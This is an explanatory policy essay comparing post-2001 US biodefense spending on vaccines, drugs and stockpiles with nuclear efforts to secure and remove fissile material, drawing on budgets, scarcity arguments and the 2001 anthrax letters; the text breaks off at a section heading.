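# Why US biodefense after 2001 relied on countermeasures while nuclear policy relied on denying material

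## The two threats and what the United States built against each

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the anthrax letters that followed within weeks, the United States government prepared for two kinds of terrorism that could kill very large numbers of people: the deliberate spread of disease and the explosion of a nuclear bomb in a city. It spent most of its biodefense money on vaccines, drugs, and the warehouses and hospitals needed to get them to patients, so that fewer people would die if an attack came. To prevent a nuclear attack, it worked mainly to find, guard and remove the uranium and plutonium needed to build a bomb. Biodefense also included some controls on material, and nuclear policy included emergency teams, but these were secondary.

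Denial means keeping attackers from getting the material, equipment, knowledge or access they need. In 1994, for example, American crews packed up nearly 600 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium at a lightly guarded metals plant in Kazakhstan and flew it to Tennessee. Mitigation means reducing the harm an attack does, through detection, treatment, protection or recovery. When anthrax spores leaked from letters in the autumn of 2001, health officials gave antibiotics to postal workers who might have inhaled them, before symptoms appeared, to reduce the number of deaths.

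Denial is easiest where there is a choke point, a scarce input or step that every attacker needs and that a government can watch or close. For nuclear weapons, the choke point is fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Mined uranium contains only about 0.7% U-235, the isotope needed for the chain reaction, so large industrial plants must enrich it, or raise that share, before it can be used in a weapon. Uranium with at least 20% U-235 is called highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapons typically use about 90%. Plutonium forms inside reactors and must be chemically separated from the spent fuel.

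The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites around the world, defines a "significant quantity" of this material as the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. That amount is 25 kg of U-235 in HEU, or 8 kg of plutonium. These figures allow for waste in manufacture, so a skilled designer might need less. At 90% enrichment, 25 kg of U-235 is contained in about 28 kg of uranium metal, which has a volume of roughly a litre and a half. At 20% enrichment, it is contained in 125 kg of uranium. A bomb's worth is therefore small enough for a thief to carry off, but few enough places hold any of the material that a government can list them.

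Germs have no obvious choke point comparable to the one for nuclear weapons. The bacterium that causes anthrax lives in soil and infects livestock in many countries, and a small sample grows into a large one. Experts disagree about whether a choke point exists at a later stage, in skill or equipment. Biodefense has instead relied mainly on medical countermeasures, which are vaccines, drugs or diagnostics meant for use against an epidemic or a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear attack. A radiological attack, such as one with a "dirty bomb," scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The later budget comparison is more complicated because the term "medical countermeasure" covers much more than defenses against germs.

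### Drugs and vaccines, 1999 to 2004

The United States began storing medicines against a biological attack before the anthrax letters. In the 1990s defectors described the scale of the Soviet Union's secret germ-weapons program, and in 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway after its attempts to attack with anthrax failed. For fiscal year 1999 Congress gave the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) $51 million to start a National Pharmaceutical Stockpile. The CDC assembled packages of antibiotics and other supplies that it could deliver anywhere in the country within 12 hours, and it sent the first one to New York on September 11, 2001.

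That September and October, someone mailed letters containing powdered anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. Sorting machines squeezed spores out through the paper of the envelopes, infecting people who never opened the letters. Two of these people, both workers at the Washington facility that had handled the senators' mail, died. In all, five people died and 17 others fell ill. Roughly 30,000 people started antibiotics as a precaution, many with pills from the stockpile. The FBI later attributed the letters to a scientist at a US Army laboratory.

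Congress responded first with money and then, in June 2002, with the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, which enlarged the stockpile and tightened the rules on who may hold dangerous pathogens in a laboratory. The laboratory rules were a form of denial, but an inexpensive one, since they consisted mostly of registration and background checks. In 2003 the stockpile took its present name, the Strategic National Stockpile, and moved briefly to the new Department of Homeland Security before returning to the Department of Health and Human Services.

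Few companies wanted to spend years developing products for the stockpile, because almost nobody outside the military buys something like an anthrax vaccine in an ordinary year. To address this, President George W. Bush proposed Project BioShield in January 2003 and signed it into law in July 2004. The program guarantees a market by committing government money to buy a countermeasure while it is still in development. In 2006 Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays for the late, expensive stages of development between laboratory research and a BioShield purchase.

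### Treaties, inspectors and locks

Governments had built the much older nuclear effort to guard against other governments. The IAEA dates from 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, every member state except the five recognized nuclear powers agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to open its nuclear material to the IAEA's accounting and inspections, known as safeguards. Inspectors check whether a state has diverted material to a weapons program. The state that owns the material remains responsible for protecting it from theft.

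The United States began to worry seriously about theft when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, leaving warheads in four new countries and fissile material at scores of sites whose guards sometimes went unpaid. Congress responded that year with a law, sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, that let the Defense Department spend money on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. The Energy Department then began to install fences, vault doors and cameras at Russian nuclear sites and to set up proper bookkeeping there. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy uranium from Russian warheads once Russia had diluted it into fuel for power plants.

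By September 2001 the United States already had programs for denying access to nuclear bomb material, with staff, contracts and working relations inside Russia. After the attacks Washington applied the same method more widely. In May 2004 the Energy Department launched the Global Threat Reduction Initiative to convert research reactors around the world to fuel that can't be used in bombs and to return their old highly enriched uranium to the countries that had supplied it. Two months later Bush signed the BioShield Act, which committed the government to buying drugs against biological attack.

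### Where the biodefense money went, 2001 to 2009

Fiscal year (FY) 2002 began on October 1, 2001, three days before health officials announced the first anthrax case, and its budget was the first to fund the response. In *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007), the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation added up what 11 federal departments and agencies spent on the threat of biological weapons. The total rose from $1.3 billion in FY2001 to $5.0 billion in FY2002. Nearly three quarters of the increase went to the Department of Health and Human Services, whose biological weapons funding grew from $324 million to almost $3 billion. The Postal Service, which had to clean buildings and protect mail, received $762 million over the two years.

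Spending peaked at $9.5 billion in FY2005, including a single allotment of about $2.5 billion for BioShield. Without that allotment, spending was $7.0 billion that year and between $6.2 and $6.8 billion in the following years. A year later, in its *Fiscal Year 2009 Federal Funding for Bioweapons Prevention and Defense* (2008), the center put total spending from FY2001 to FY2009 at about $57 billion. That total is somewhat less certain than the earlier figures because it includes an estimate for FY2008 and the administration's request for FY2009. Health and Human Services accounts for 55% of it, the Defense Department for about a fifth (much of it to protect troops), and BioShield for a tenth.

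In 2007 the center reported that less than 2% of all bioweapons-related funding since FY2001 had gone to denial, which it calls prevention and describes as efforts to stop states, terrorists and others from developing, acquiring and using biological weapons. Its tables run to FY2008 and total $48.3 billion, so prevention got at most about $970 million over eight years, or about $120 million a year. The center does not itemize these efforts, and its tables sort the money by agency rather than purpose, so nobody can check the percentage line by line. The State, Commerce and Energy departments, which probably handled diplomacy, export controls and work with foreign laboratories, together received 0.8% of the total. Some Defense Department money for prevention abroad would add to that, which is consistent with a figure under 2%.

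The center campaigns for arms control and argues in both of its budget papers that stronger prevention is essential to national security, so a narrow definition of prevention would suit its case. Spending also understates denial that works through rules, because the Treasury pays little to forbid an unregistered laboratory from holding plague bacteria. And the share was rising. The center reported that by April 2008 prevention funding had more than doubled since FY2007. But even if the center had missed four dollars of prevention for every one it counted, the share would still be under 10%.

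### The budgets in 2026

Twenty-five years on, the two efforts cost about the same, judging by their main civilian accounts. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), a branch of Health and Human Services, now runs BARDA, BioShield and the stockpile. Its FY2026 operating plan gives $1,050 million to BARDA, $850 million to BioShield and $1,000 million to the stockpile, or $2.9 billion in total. The corresponding nuclear account, Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation, belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that also maintains American warheads. NNSA's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* puts that account at $2.37 billion for FY2026. The table lists the lines of both beside the administration's FY2027 requests, as given by NNSA and in ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*.

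| Budget line ($ million) | What it mainly pays for | FY2026 | FY2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | Late-stage development of countermeasures | 1,050 | 654 | −38% |
| Project BioShield | Purchase of countermeasures | 850 | 725 | −15% |
| Strategic National Stockpile | Storage and upkeep of medical supplies | 1,000 | 938 | −6% |
| **Three biodefense lines** | | **2,900** | **2,318** | **−20%** |
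| Material Management and Minimization | Removing HEU and plutonium from civilian use | 328 | 266 | −19% |
| Global Material Security | Security of material abroad, detection of smuggling | 525 | 391 | −26% |
| Nonproliferation and Arms Control | Support for IAEA safeguards, export reviews | 212 | 214 | +1% |
| Nonproliferation research and development | Detecting foreign weapons work and explosions | 809 | 819 | +1% |
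| Nuclear Counterterrorism and Incident Response | Threat assessment, emergency teams | 531 | 686 | +29% |
| **Whole nuclear nonproliferation account** | | **2,367** | **2,390** | **+1%** |

(The nuclear total also takes in small sums for construction, pensions and money left over from earlier years.)

Spending on the two fields is about the same only for these accounts. The biodefense accounts exclude research on dangerous pathogens at the National Institutes of Health and the Defense Department's vaccines for troops. The nuclear accounts exclude what NNSA pays to guard its own weapons sites and to move warheads and material between them, which came to about $1.7 billion in FY2026. That spending also keeps bomb material from thieves, and including it brings the nuclear total to about $4 billion. On any of these counts, each field receives substantial funding, in the single-digit billions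 of dollars a year.

Every line in ASPR's FY2026 plan, from BARDA to the Medical Reserve Corps, funds preparation for an outbreak, an attack or some other disaster, and none is for keeping pathogens or equipment out of an attacker's hands. The government does pay for biological denial through laboratory inspections and cooperation with foreign governments, but those budgets are outside the agency that leads on countermeasures. In the nuclear account, by contrast, about 78% of FY2026 program money goes to removing or securing material, supporting inspections, or detecting foreign weapons programs early, and 22% goes to Nuclear Counterterrorism and Incident Response.

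That last program falls partly between the two categories. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026), it evaluates nuclear and radiological threats, prepares emergency plans, and includes the Nuclear Emergency Support Team, which provided security at events such as the 2026 World Cup. A team that searches a stadium for a hidden device is trying to stop an attack by people who already have their material, so denial has failed but there is not yet any harm to reduce. The 22% figure includes the whole program as mitigation, so it slightly overstates how much the nuclear account resembles the biological one.

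BioShield covers chemical, radiological and nuclear agents as well as biological ones, although the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts it as bioweapons funding. The government has used it to buy drugs for people with bone marrow damaged by radiation, so the biodefense budget pays for part of the country's mitigation of a nuclear attack. Global Material Security also deals with more than nuclear bomb material. It is working to end US use of blood irradiators that contain cesium chloride, a radioactive powder well suited to a dirty bomb, by the end of 2027.

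### The FY2027 request and Congress

For FY2027 the administration proposed to cut both fields, though the nuclear total doesn't show it. ASPR's three countermeasure lines would fall by $582 million, partly because ASPR wants to move some staff costs to a new management line. About $105 million of BARDA's reduction is salaries and expenses that would move there, along with the stockpile's salaries. Without that transfer, BARDA's cut would be nearer $290 million, or 28%. ASPR would also end the $240 million Hospital Preparedness Program. It says its increases would go mainly to bringing the manufacture of key drug ingredients back to the United States, which would protect the supply of medicines in ordinary times as well as in an attack.

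On the nuclear side, the 1% rise combines a cut to securing material with an increase for counterterrorism and incident response. Funding for the two offices that remove and secure material would fall from $853 million in FY2026 to $656 million under the request, while funding for counterterrorism and response would rise from $531 million to $686 million. Only part of this shift reflects a change of policy. A presidential order of May 2025 halted the plan to dilute and bury surplus American plutonium. But NNSA says it cut Global Material Security because the office is still using extra money that Congress gave it for FY2026, and part of the cut at Material Management and Minimization reflects the transfer of some plant operations to the weapons budget.

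The House Appropriations Committee granted neither request. The Congressional Research Service reports that in May 2026 the committee voted $2.08 billion for nuclear nonproliferation, $305 million less than the administration requested and $282 million below the FY2026 level. In its report, the committee wrote that the reductions were "intended to reduce foreign long-term dependency on the United States" and to refocus Global Material Security on the work that matters most to national security. The House and Senate armed services committees, which authorize programs but do not fund them, endorsed the requested $2.39 billion.

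The same committee moved the opposite way on biodefense. Its health bill, which passed on a party-line vote of 34 to 28, adds $105 million for developing and buying countermeasures, according to the House Appropriations Committee. The administration had asked for several hundred million less. BioShield and the stockpile would both gain, while hospital preparedness would lose $237 million and ASPR as a whole $44 million (Rock-Torcivia 2026, *House puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research, cuts CDC by $1 billion*). If the House committee had written the final law, countermeasure funding would have grown in the same year that the nuclear account shrank by an eighth.

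The Senate released its drafts of both bills late. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft of the energy and water bill, which funds NNSA, on November 12, 2026. The draft would give the agency more than the House would, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*, but that comparison includes warheads as well as nonproliferation, so it shows little about nonproliferation funding alone. On November 16, the committee released the health bill, which covers BARDA, BioShield and the stockpile, in a package of five bills (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The committee's chair, Susan Collins, had not announced whether or when members would meet to debate the drafts, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026), which cites the trade site SpacePolicyOnline.

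Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when FY2027 began on October 1. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026), relying on the Congressional Research Service, describes a stopgap law of September 2 that runs to December 11 and holds military construction largely at FY2026 levels. Stopgaps normally treat other programs the same way, so as of mid-November 2026 the FY2026 column was still the best guide to government spending on either threat. Congress had not enacted the requested cuts to BARDA and to the removal of nuclear material.

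## The view that scarce bomb material decided it

The simplest explanation is that bomb material is scarce enough to guard and germs are not, so the government guarded the material and prepared to treat disease. If this is right, Congress and successive presidents were mostly responding to physical constraints and would have chosen much the same two policies whatever their politics.

Christopher Chyba made this case in *Toward Biological Security* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2002), while the government was still deciding how to spend the money Congress had voted after the anthrax letters. Chyba was codirector of Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation and had served on President Clinton's National Security Council staff. He wrote that the label "weapons of mass destruction" misled officials by making nuclear, chemical and biological weapons sound like versions of one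 device.

### A line from nuclear to cyber weapons

Chyba arranged weapons along a line, with nuclear weapons at one end, followed by chemical, radiological and biological weapons, and finally cyberweapons, which he added for illustration. Nonproliferation, the effort to keep weapons from governments and groups that lack them, gets harder along the line. A rough measure of the difficulty is the number of places inspectors would have to watch. In 2002 the IAEA monitored more than 1,000 nuclear facilities, while the inspectors who enforce the ban on chemical weapons had more than 6,000 to cover. A cyberattack could come from almost any of the 100 million or more computers then on the internet, so inspection would have meant unannounced visits to homes and businesses.

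Chyba's nuclear argument begins with the enrichment plants and reactors that make bomb material, which are big, few and hard to hide. Inspectors can monitor the ones a government declares, and foreign intelligence services may find the ones it doesn't. Chyba called these requirements "conspicuous bottlenecks" and gave them part of the credit for a reasonably good record on nonproliferation. He acknowledged that Iraq had made significant progress in enriching uranium while under IAEA inspection. But in 1992 the agency's inspectors noticed discrepancies showing that North Korea had run a plutonium plant more often than it had declared.

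A group that steals weapons-grade material needs neither a reactor nor an enrichment plant. According to Chyba and Greninger (2004), in *Biotechnology and Bioterrorism*, even gas centrifuges, the enrichment method that most favors a would-be nuclear power, were beyond any group without a state behind it. Unless a government hands over material, a terrorist group must therefore steal it or buy it from a thief. This means that policy against nuclear terrorism can focus on existing stocks.

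Very little of this applies to germs. Governments originally got the agents for their weapons programs from natural outbreaks, and research laboratories share dangerous strains for legitimate work. An attacker needs only a small amount to start, and the equipment for growing bacteria in quantity is common in the drug industry and even in brewing. In 2002, hundreds of collections around the world held dangerous organisms. Chyba wanted governments to secure them, but even if every collection were guarded, the same organisms would still turn up on farms and in hospitals.

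Reproduction also undermines the accounting on which IAEA safeguards depend. An inspector can weigh the uranium at a plant, compare the result with the records and notice that 25 kg is missing. Someone can copy a bacterial culture and leave the original in the freezer, so the laboratory's inventory still balances. An inventory also cannot begin until the organism reaches a laboratory. *Genome Editing Dilemma*, a later review, contrasts this limit with the IAEA's control of uranium and plutonium.

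Natural outbreaks can supply pathogens in large quantities, and nothing comparable happens with plutonium. The Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 left an estimated 300,000 samples in dozens of facilities across several countries, according to *Make science evolve into a One Health approach to improve health*, a white paper that counts such outbreaks as potential "proliferation events." Facilities that hold samples like these often have poor security or none.

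To argue for defense, Chyba had to show more than that biological weapons were hard to stop, because the United States had for decades also relied on the threat of retaliation. That threat works badly against people who hope to stay anonymous or who don't fear punishment, and disease makes anonymity easier. In 1984 followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh infected 750 people in Oregon with salmonella, and the authorities took more than a year to establish that the outbreak was deliberate. Because nonproliferation and deterrence were both weaker than in the nuclear case, Chyba concluded that biological strategy "should lean more heavily toward defense" than nuclear or chemical strategy had.

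He also gave a reason for defense unrelated to scarcity. More than 30 new diseases had entered the human population in the previous quarter-century, and better surveillance of outbreaks would help against the next new disease even if no terrorist ever attacked again. So a reader could reject the article's argument about bottlenecks and still accept much of the spending it recommends.

### Koblentz on cost and concealment

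*Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz 2003) compares the cost of producing biological agents with that of producing fissile material. Its main figures come from a 1993 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which estimated $10 million for a simple fermentation plant suitable for biological agents, tens of millions for a nerve agent plant and hundreds of millions for a plant to make fissile material. In 1999 a Pentagon agency spent $1.6 million building a small facility capable of producing biological agents. Koblentz also cites a 1969 United Nations study in which causing the same density of civilian casualties cost $800 with nuclear weapons and $1 with biological ones, but he notes that the method behind those figures is unknown, so they deserve little weight.

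The plant estimates are more useful, but they cover only part of an attacker's costs. A whole weapons program costs much more than the plant, and the price of a fermenter does not include the people who know how to use it. Koblentz wrote that attackers could overcome the technical obstacles "given the proper materials, skills, and equipment," which does not settle how hard the skills are to acquire.

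Koblentz also argues that biological weapons programs are hard to detect. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and possession of germ weapons but has no provisions for verifying compliance. Inspectors would struggle to tell a weapons program from a legitimate one, because vaccine makers and defensive laboratories do nearly the same research, testing and production. Advanced biotechnology has also removed the need for large dedicated plants and stockpiles, which used to be the best physical evidence of cheating. He thinks export controls can slow a weapons program but can't stop a determined government.

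American officials used a version of this reasoning. In July 2001, two months before the attacks, the Bush administration rejected a draft agreement to strengthen compliance with the convention. According to Koblentz, officials said the agreement's inspections would be too weak to find a hidden weapons program yet intrusive enough to expose commercial and military secrets. The administration also declared the convention "inherently unverifiable," according to Chyba and Greninger. This is the best evidence in either work that the physical argument influenced a decision rather than only explaining it afterward. The evidence is mixed because protecting American companies and biodefense laboratories is a political choice, and a government with other priorities might have accepted weak inspections as better than none.

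Later writers mostly accept that bomb material is harder to obtain than pathogens. According to *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* (2009), intelligence estimates appear to agree that terrorists would face fewer hurdles in acquiring and spreading a deadly pathogen than in obtaining bomb material and assembling a device. *Countering Bioterrorism* (2007), from CSBA, a Washington think tank that studies defense budgets, judged that biological weapons may be "substantially easier to acquire" than nuclear ones, but warned that some people had overstated how easily a terrorist group could use them to kill on a large scale.

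Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has written a book on why germ weapons are hard to make, raises a more basic objection. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, she agrees that nobody can build a nuclear weapon without fissile material, but she objects that analysts judge germ weapons by a framework developed mainly for nuclear ones. Analysts who look for a scarce material, as they would for nuclear weapons, will find none in biology and may conclude that it has no barrier at all. Chyba showed that the material is plentiful, not that every later step is easy, and he noted that Aum Shinrikyo had failed with anthrax despite its money and scientists.

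### Chemical weapons

If scarcity explains the choice between denial and mitigation, the threats in the middle of Chyba's line should get a mixture of both. Chemical weapons are the better documented of the two middle threats. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to check that members destroy their stocks and that their chemical industries don't make new ones. When Chyba wrote, the United States, Russia, India and South Korea had declared about 70,000 metric tons of chemical agents. Russia had not begun destroying its 40,000 tons, some of which was vulnerable to theft.

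The Chemical Weapons Convention eliminated declared stocks as its founders intended, but slowly. The US Army took from August 2003 to September 2011 to burn the weapons at one depot in Anniston, Alabama, which held about 7% of the original American stockpile. Russia finished destroying its stocks in 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, eliminating the last of some 72,000 tons that member states had declared. The convention now has 193 members, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside it. Iraq, whose absence Chyba regretted, has joined.

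The larger number of sites makes industry harder to inspect. In the late 2010s the OPCW inspected about 240 industrial sites a year. At that pace, visiting 6,000 sites once would take 25 years, so inspectors go more often to the plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals and rely on declarations and the chance of a visit for the rest. This denies material less thoroughly than cameras and audits at a uranium plant, but governments still thought it worth having.

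The regime was less effective against governments that lied and against chemicals with common civilian uses. Syria's army attacked the Damascus suburb of Ghouta with the nerve agent sarin in August 2013, and Syria joined the convention three weeks later under American and Russian pressure. By June 2014 its entire declared stockpile had left the country or been destroyed. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped both sarin and chlorine in 2017. The sarin means that Syria had hidden some of its program or rebuilt it. Chlorine is even harder for inspectors to control, because cities use it to disinfect drinking water.

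Among chemical weapons, then, control worked better on agents that require special plants and ingredients than on a common industrial gas, as the scarcity argument would predict. The terrorist group Aum Shinrikyo also fits the pattern, since it made its own sarin from chemicals it bought, partly through front companies, before the convention took effect.

At home the United States combined the two approaches. From 2007 the Department of Homeland Security required plants with large amounts of dangerous chemicals to protect those chemicals against theft and sabotage, until Congress let the program lapse in July 2023. To limit the harm from an attack, the managers of the Strategic National Stockpile placed containers of nerve agent antidote in hospitals and fire stations around the country, because victims need treatment far sooner than the 12 hours a warehouse delivery could take.

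### Radioactive sources

Chyba put radiological weapons on his line but did not analyze them. Their likely ingredients are sealed capsules of material such as cesium-137 and cobalt-60, which hospitals use to treat cancer and irradiate blood, and industry uses to inspect welds and sterilize equipment. *Health implications of radiological terrorism*, a medical review from Israel, points out that attackers could use these materials to contaminate people and places without sophisticated weaponry. A fission bomb, by contrast, would take expertise, substantial facilities and a great deal of money.

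These sources are far more widely scattered than bomb material, but unlike germs they don't multiply, and each one can have a serial number, so governments can track them individually. In 2003 the IAEA's member states approved a revised code of conduct that asks each country to keep a register of its most dangerous sources. Since 2009 American hospitals and companies have had to report to a national tracking system whenever they receive, transfer or dispose of such a source. The Energy Department pays for locks and alarms at many of the buildings that house the sources and removes unwanted ones. It also helps hospitals replace cesium blood irradiators with X-ray machines, which do the same job without radioactive material that could be stolen.

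The government also prepared to treat people. In 2003 and 2004, the Food and Drug Administration approved two kinds of drug that help the body get rid of cesium or plutonium, and BioShield later added its bone marrow drugs. The Israeli review urges doctors to prepare further by learning the signs of radiation exposure and planning a response before an attack.

A 1987 accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia suggests why drugs would have a limited role after a dirty bomb. Scavengers took a cesium source from an abandoned clinic and broke it open, and four people died. The authorities checked about 112,000 people for contamination, demolished houses and removed tons of soil. Drugs helped some of the patients but could not decontaminate buildings or soil. A dirty bomb would probably do most of its damage in the same way, through fear, evacuation and cleanup, so securing radioactive sources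 protects against harm that a medical stockpile can't reduce.

### Whether the mix follows scarcity

The pattern across threats broadly fits this view. Denial takes about 78% of the main nuclear account but got less than 2% of early funding against bioweapons, by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's narrow count. Funding against chemical and radiological threats included substantial amounts for both denial and countermeasures, though official budgets don't break the money down enough to calculate percentages. Cybersecurity, at the opposite end from nuclear policy, relies heavily on patching and repairing the defender's own computers.

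Policy does not fit Chyba's sequence exactly. Radiological weapons come after chemical ones, but the government has arguably put more into removing and guarding radioactive sources than into protecting chemical plants, where it gave up its own program. How well treatment works also changes along the sequence. Doctors can do almost nothing about the blast of a nuclear bomb, but they can save victims of nerve gas if they act within minutes, and they have days to treat many infections. If governments bought treatment wherever it worked, policy would follow nearly the same sequence, so the intermediate cases support the scarcity explanation without ruling out this alternative.

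### The strong claim and the weak claim

The scarcity explanation has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that biology has no choke point, so the United States had to rely on mitigation. The weak version is that denial was harder in biology and so received a smaller share of the effort.

Chyba didn't make the strong claim. His article calls for international standards for storing and shipping dangerous organisms, an inventory of the American facilities that hold them, and closer work with the Russian institutes that had made Soviet germ weapons. He complained that the government had focused on stockpiles and hospitals at home and had so far ignored most international measures. Two years later, Chyba and Greninger warned against the "silver bullet fallacy," the idea that a step isn't worth taking unless it solves the whole problem. Chyba also wrote in a short piece that disease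 surveillance and response could not substitute for effective verification of the Biological Weapons Convention. His *Biotechnology and the Challenge to Arms Control* raises doubts about inspecting a small-scale, widely available technology but adds that this is "not a counsel for despair."

The strong claim also has a logical gap. Even if denial is impossible, reliance on mitigation follows only if mitigation works and nothing else does. During the Cold War the United States could neither take away the Soviet Union's warheads nor protect its own cities from them, and it relied on the threat of retaliation. That option and others remain against governments with germ weapons. *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection of essays published by the nonprofit NTI, covers ways to persuade states that such weapons aren't worth having. Much of this would not work against terrorists because of Chyba's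 point about anonymous attackers, but that point is about deterrence and would hold even if anthrax were rare.

The abundance of pathogens makes mitigation harder, too. Koblentz reported that a new biodefense vaccine took eight to ten years and $300 million to $400 million to develop, while turning a pathogen into a weapon took two to three years. Most national weapons programs had worked on ten to fifteen agents, and most vaccines protect against only one. He concluded that the attacker had a strong advantage. Chyba and Greninger added that, in the long run, a competent enemy might get around whatever countermeasure the government had bought. Cheap and varied pathogens are hard to keep from an attacker, but they also strain the budget for vaccines, and scarcity alone doesn't explain why the second problem would be more manageable.

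Koblentz considered the biological threat more manageable because infections take time to develop and medicine can act in the meantime. He returned to this point in a later article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, replying to a proposal that countries replace some nuclear weapons with biological ones as a deterrent. Nothing protects effectively against a nuclear attack, he argued, but masks, vaccines, early detection and drugs can all reduce the effects of a biological one, so no government could count on germs to inflict the damage it threatened. In this argument, the two weapons differ in what happens after an attack, and the supply of raw material hardly matters.

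The weak claim fits the record much better, because the United States never stopped trying to deny others the means to make biological weapons. Over 15 years it took many steps to keep legitimate research from making such weapons easier to build, according to *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* (2017). It also funded biological work in the program that secured Soviet weapons. Chyba wrote that this work had recently risen from 3% to 10% of the program's budget, and he considered 10% the minimum.

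But the weak claim doesn't establish how small the share for denial should be. Chyba gave no figure for the balance he wanted, and 20% would have counted as leaning toward defense, as 2% does. Nor does the difficulty of denial by itself justify spending less on it. Guarding 6,000 sites costs more than guarding 1,000, so a harder job could call for a bigger budget. To justify a small one, an official has to believe that more money would achieve little, and that depends on whether some later stage of making a germ weapon requires something that can be withheld.

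Smallpox comes closest to testing scarcity apart from the other explanations, because the virus, like bomb material, is scarce. Vaccination eradicated the disease from nature, and officially the virus survives in only two guarded laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. If scarcity decided policy, the government should have concentrated on securing those laboratories. Instead, it decided to stockpile enough vaccine for every American. Defenders of the scarcity view can answer that the Soviet Union had reportedly made smallpox into a weapon, so nobody could be sure that the two laboratories held the only samples. But officials had the same worry about Soviet uranium and responded by looking harder for it, whereas for smallpox they could buy a vaccine.

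## The view that the chance to treat victims decided it

US smallpox policy is easier to explain if officials were thinking about treating victims rather than controlling material. An infected person usually stays well for one to two weeks, and vaccination within about three days of exposure generally prevents the disease or makes it milder. A government that learns of an outbreak can therefore protect many of the people around the first patients. Doctors can do nothing comparable for people near a nuclear explosion. On this view, the United States relied on mitigation against germs and denial against nuclear bombs because disease, unlike a nuclear explosion, leaves time to save people after an attack.

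President Bush gave part of this reasoning in *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-18* (2007), which covers medical countermeasures. He wrote that biological agents as a class offer "the greatest opportunity" for medical mitigation, and he set the government's priorities for countermeasures accordingly. For nuclear and radiological threats, he asked only for better ways to measure the dose a person has received and for drugs "as appropriate."

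The Department of Health and Human Services had been planning along the same lines, and published a draft of its countermeasures strategy for comment in the Federal Register (2006). A trade article, *plotting medical counter measures out to 2023*, quotes the department's planning text, which described a "general consensus" that medicine could do most against biological agents and less against other threats. According to CIDRAP News' *HHS offers plan for defense against biological threats* (2007), the purchasing plan that followed covered 14 threats, 12 of them biological.

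These documents are good evidence of how officials divided countermeasure money among threats, but weaker evidence of why the government initially chose countermeasures over denial. They came five years after Congress first raised biodefense spending, and in his directive, Bush called preventing an attack the primary goal.

### The medical response to the anthrax letters

Officials already had one real attack, with anthrax, to learn from. Anthrax is most dangerous when inhaled. The first symptoms, such as fever, cough and fatigue, are easy to mistake for flu. A few days later the patient suddenly struggles to breathe and goes into shock. Antibiotics kill the bacteria but don't remove toxin already released, so they work better if started before this second stage, and best if started before any symptoms.

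*Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2002) is the CDC's main account of the outbreak. Of the 22 patients, 11 had inhaled spores, including all five who died, and the other 11 had skin infections. Investigators could date the exposure of six postal workers, who fell ill an average of 4.5 days later.

An estimated 32,000 people began taking antibiotics, and officials advised about 10,300 of them to continue for 60 days because spores can lie dormant in the lungs. *Triage Algorithms for Mass-Casualty Bioterrorism*, a 2023 review, reports that illness usually begins less than a week after exposure but can take up to two months.

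The best evidence for early treatment comes from comparing two groups exposed to the same mailing. On October 15 staff in Senator Tom Daschle's office opened an envelope of powder with a note identifying it as anthrax. Investigators swabbed the noses of 625 people who might have breathed in spores and found spores in 28. Staff members started antibiotics promptly, and none developed the disease. Jernigan and colleagues concluded that the drugs had "almost certainly averted disease in senate staff."

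The same envelope had passed through the Brentwood sorting center in Washington. Officials did not expect a sealed envelope to infect the people who handled it, and at the time recommended antibiotics only for people directly exposed to a contaminated letter. On October 16 four Brentwood workers fell ill, including the two who died. All four too had several days after exposure when antibiotics could have helped, but nobody knew they needed them.

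Timing also mattered for people who were already sick. Of the first ten patients with inhalational anthrax, six received an effective antibiotic on the day they first sought care, while still in the early stage of illness, and all six survived. The other four had severe symptoms before they received an effective drug, and all four died. Among the 82 cases published worldwide by 2005, about 92% of patients outside the 2001 attack died, compared with 45% in the attack. Of all the patients who reached the second stage, 97% died, whatever treatment they received. Better hospital care and drug combinations probably explain some of the improvement over older cases, but the difference between early and late treatment is large.

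Doctors could miss the early stage of the disease. Emergency departments sent two of the 11 inhalational anthrax patients home with diagnoses of a stomach infection or a virus, according to *Syndromic Surveillance and Bioterrorism-related Epidemics*. Hospitals admitted both a day later.

### How many cases the antibiotics prevented

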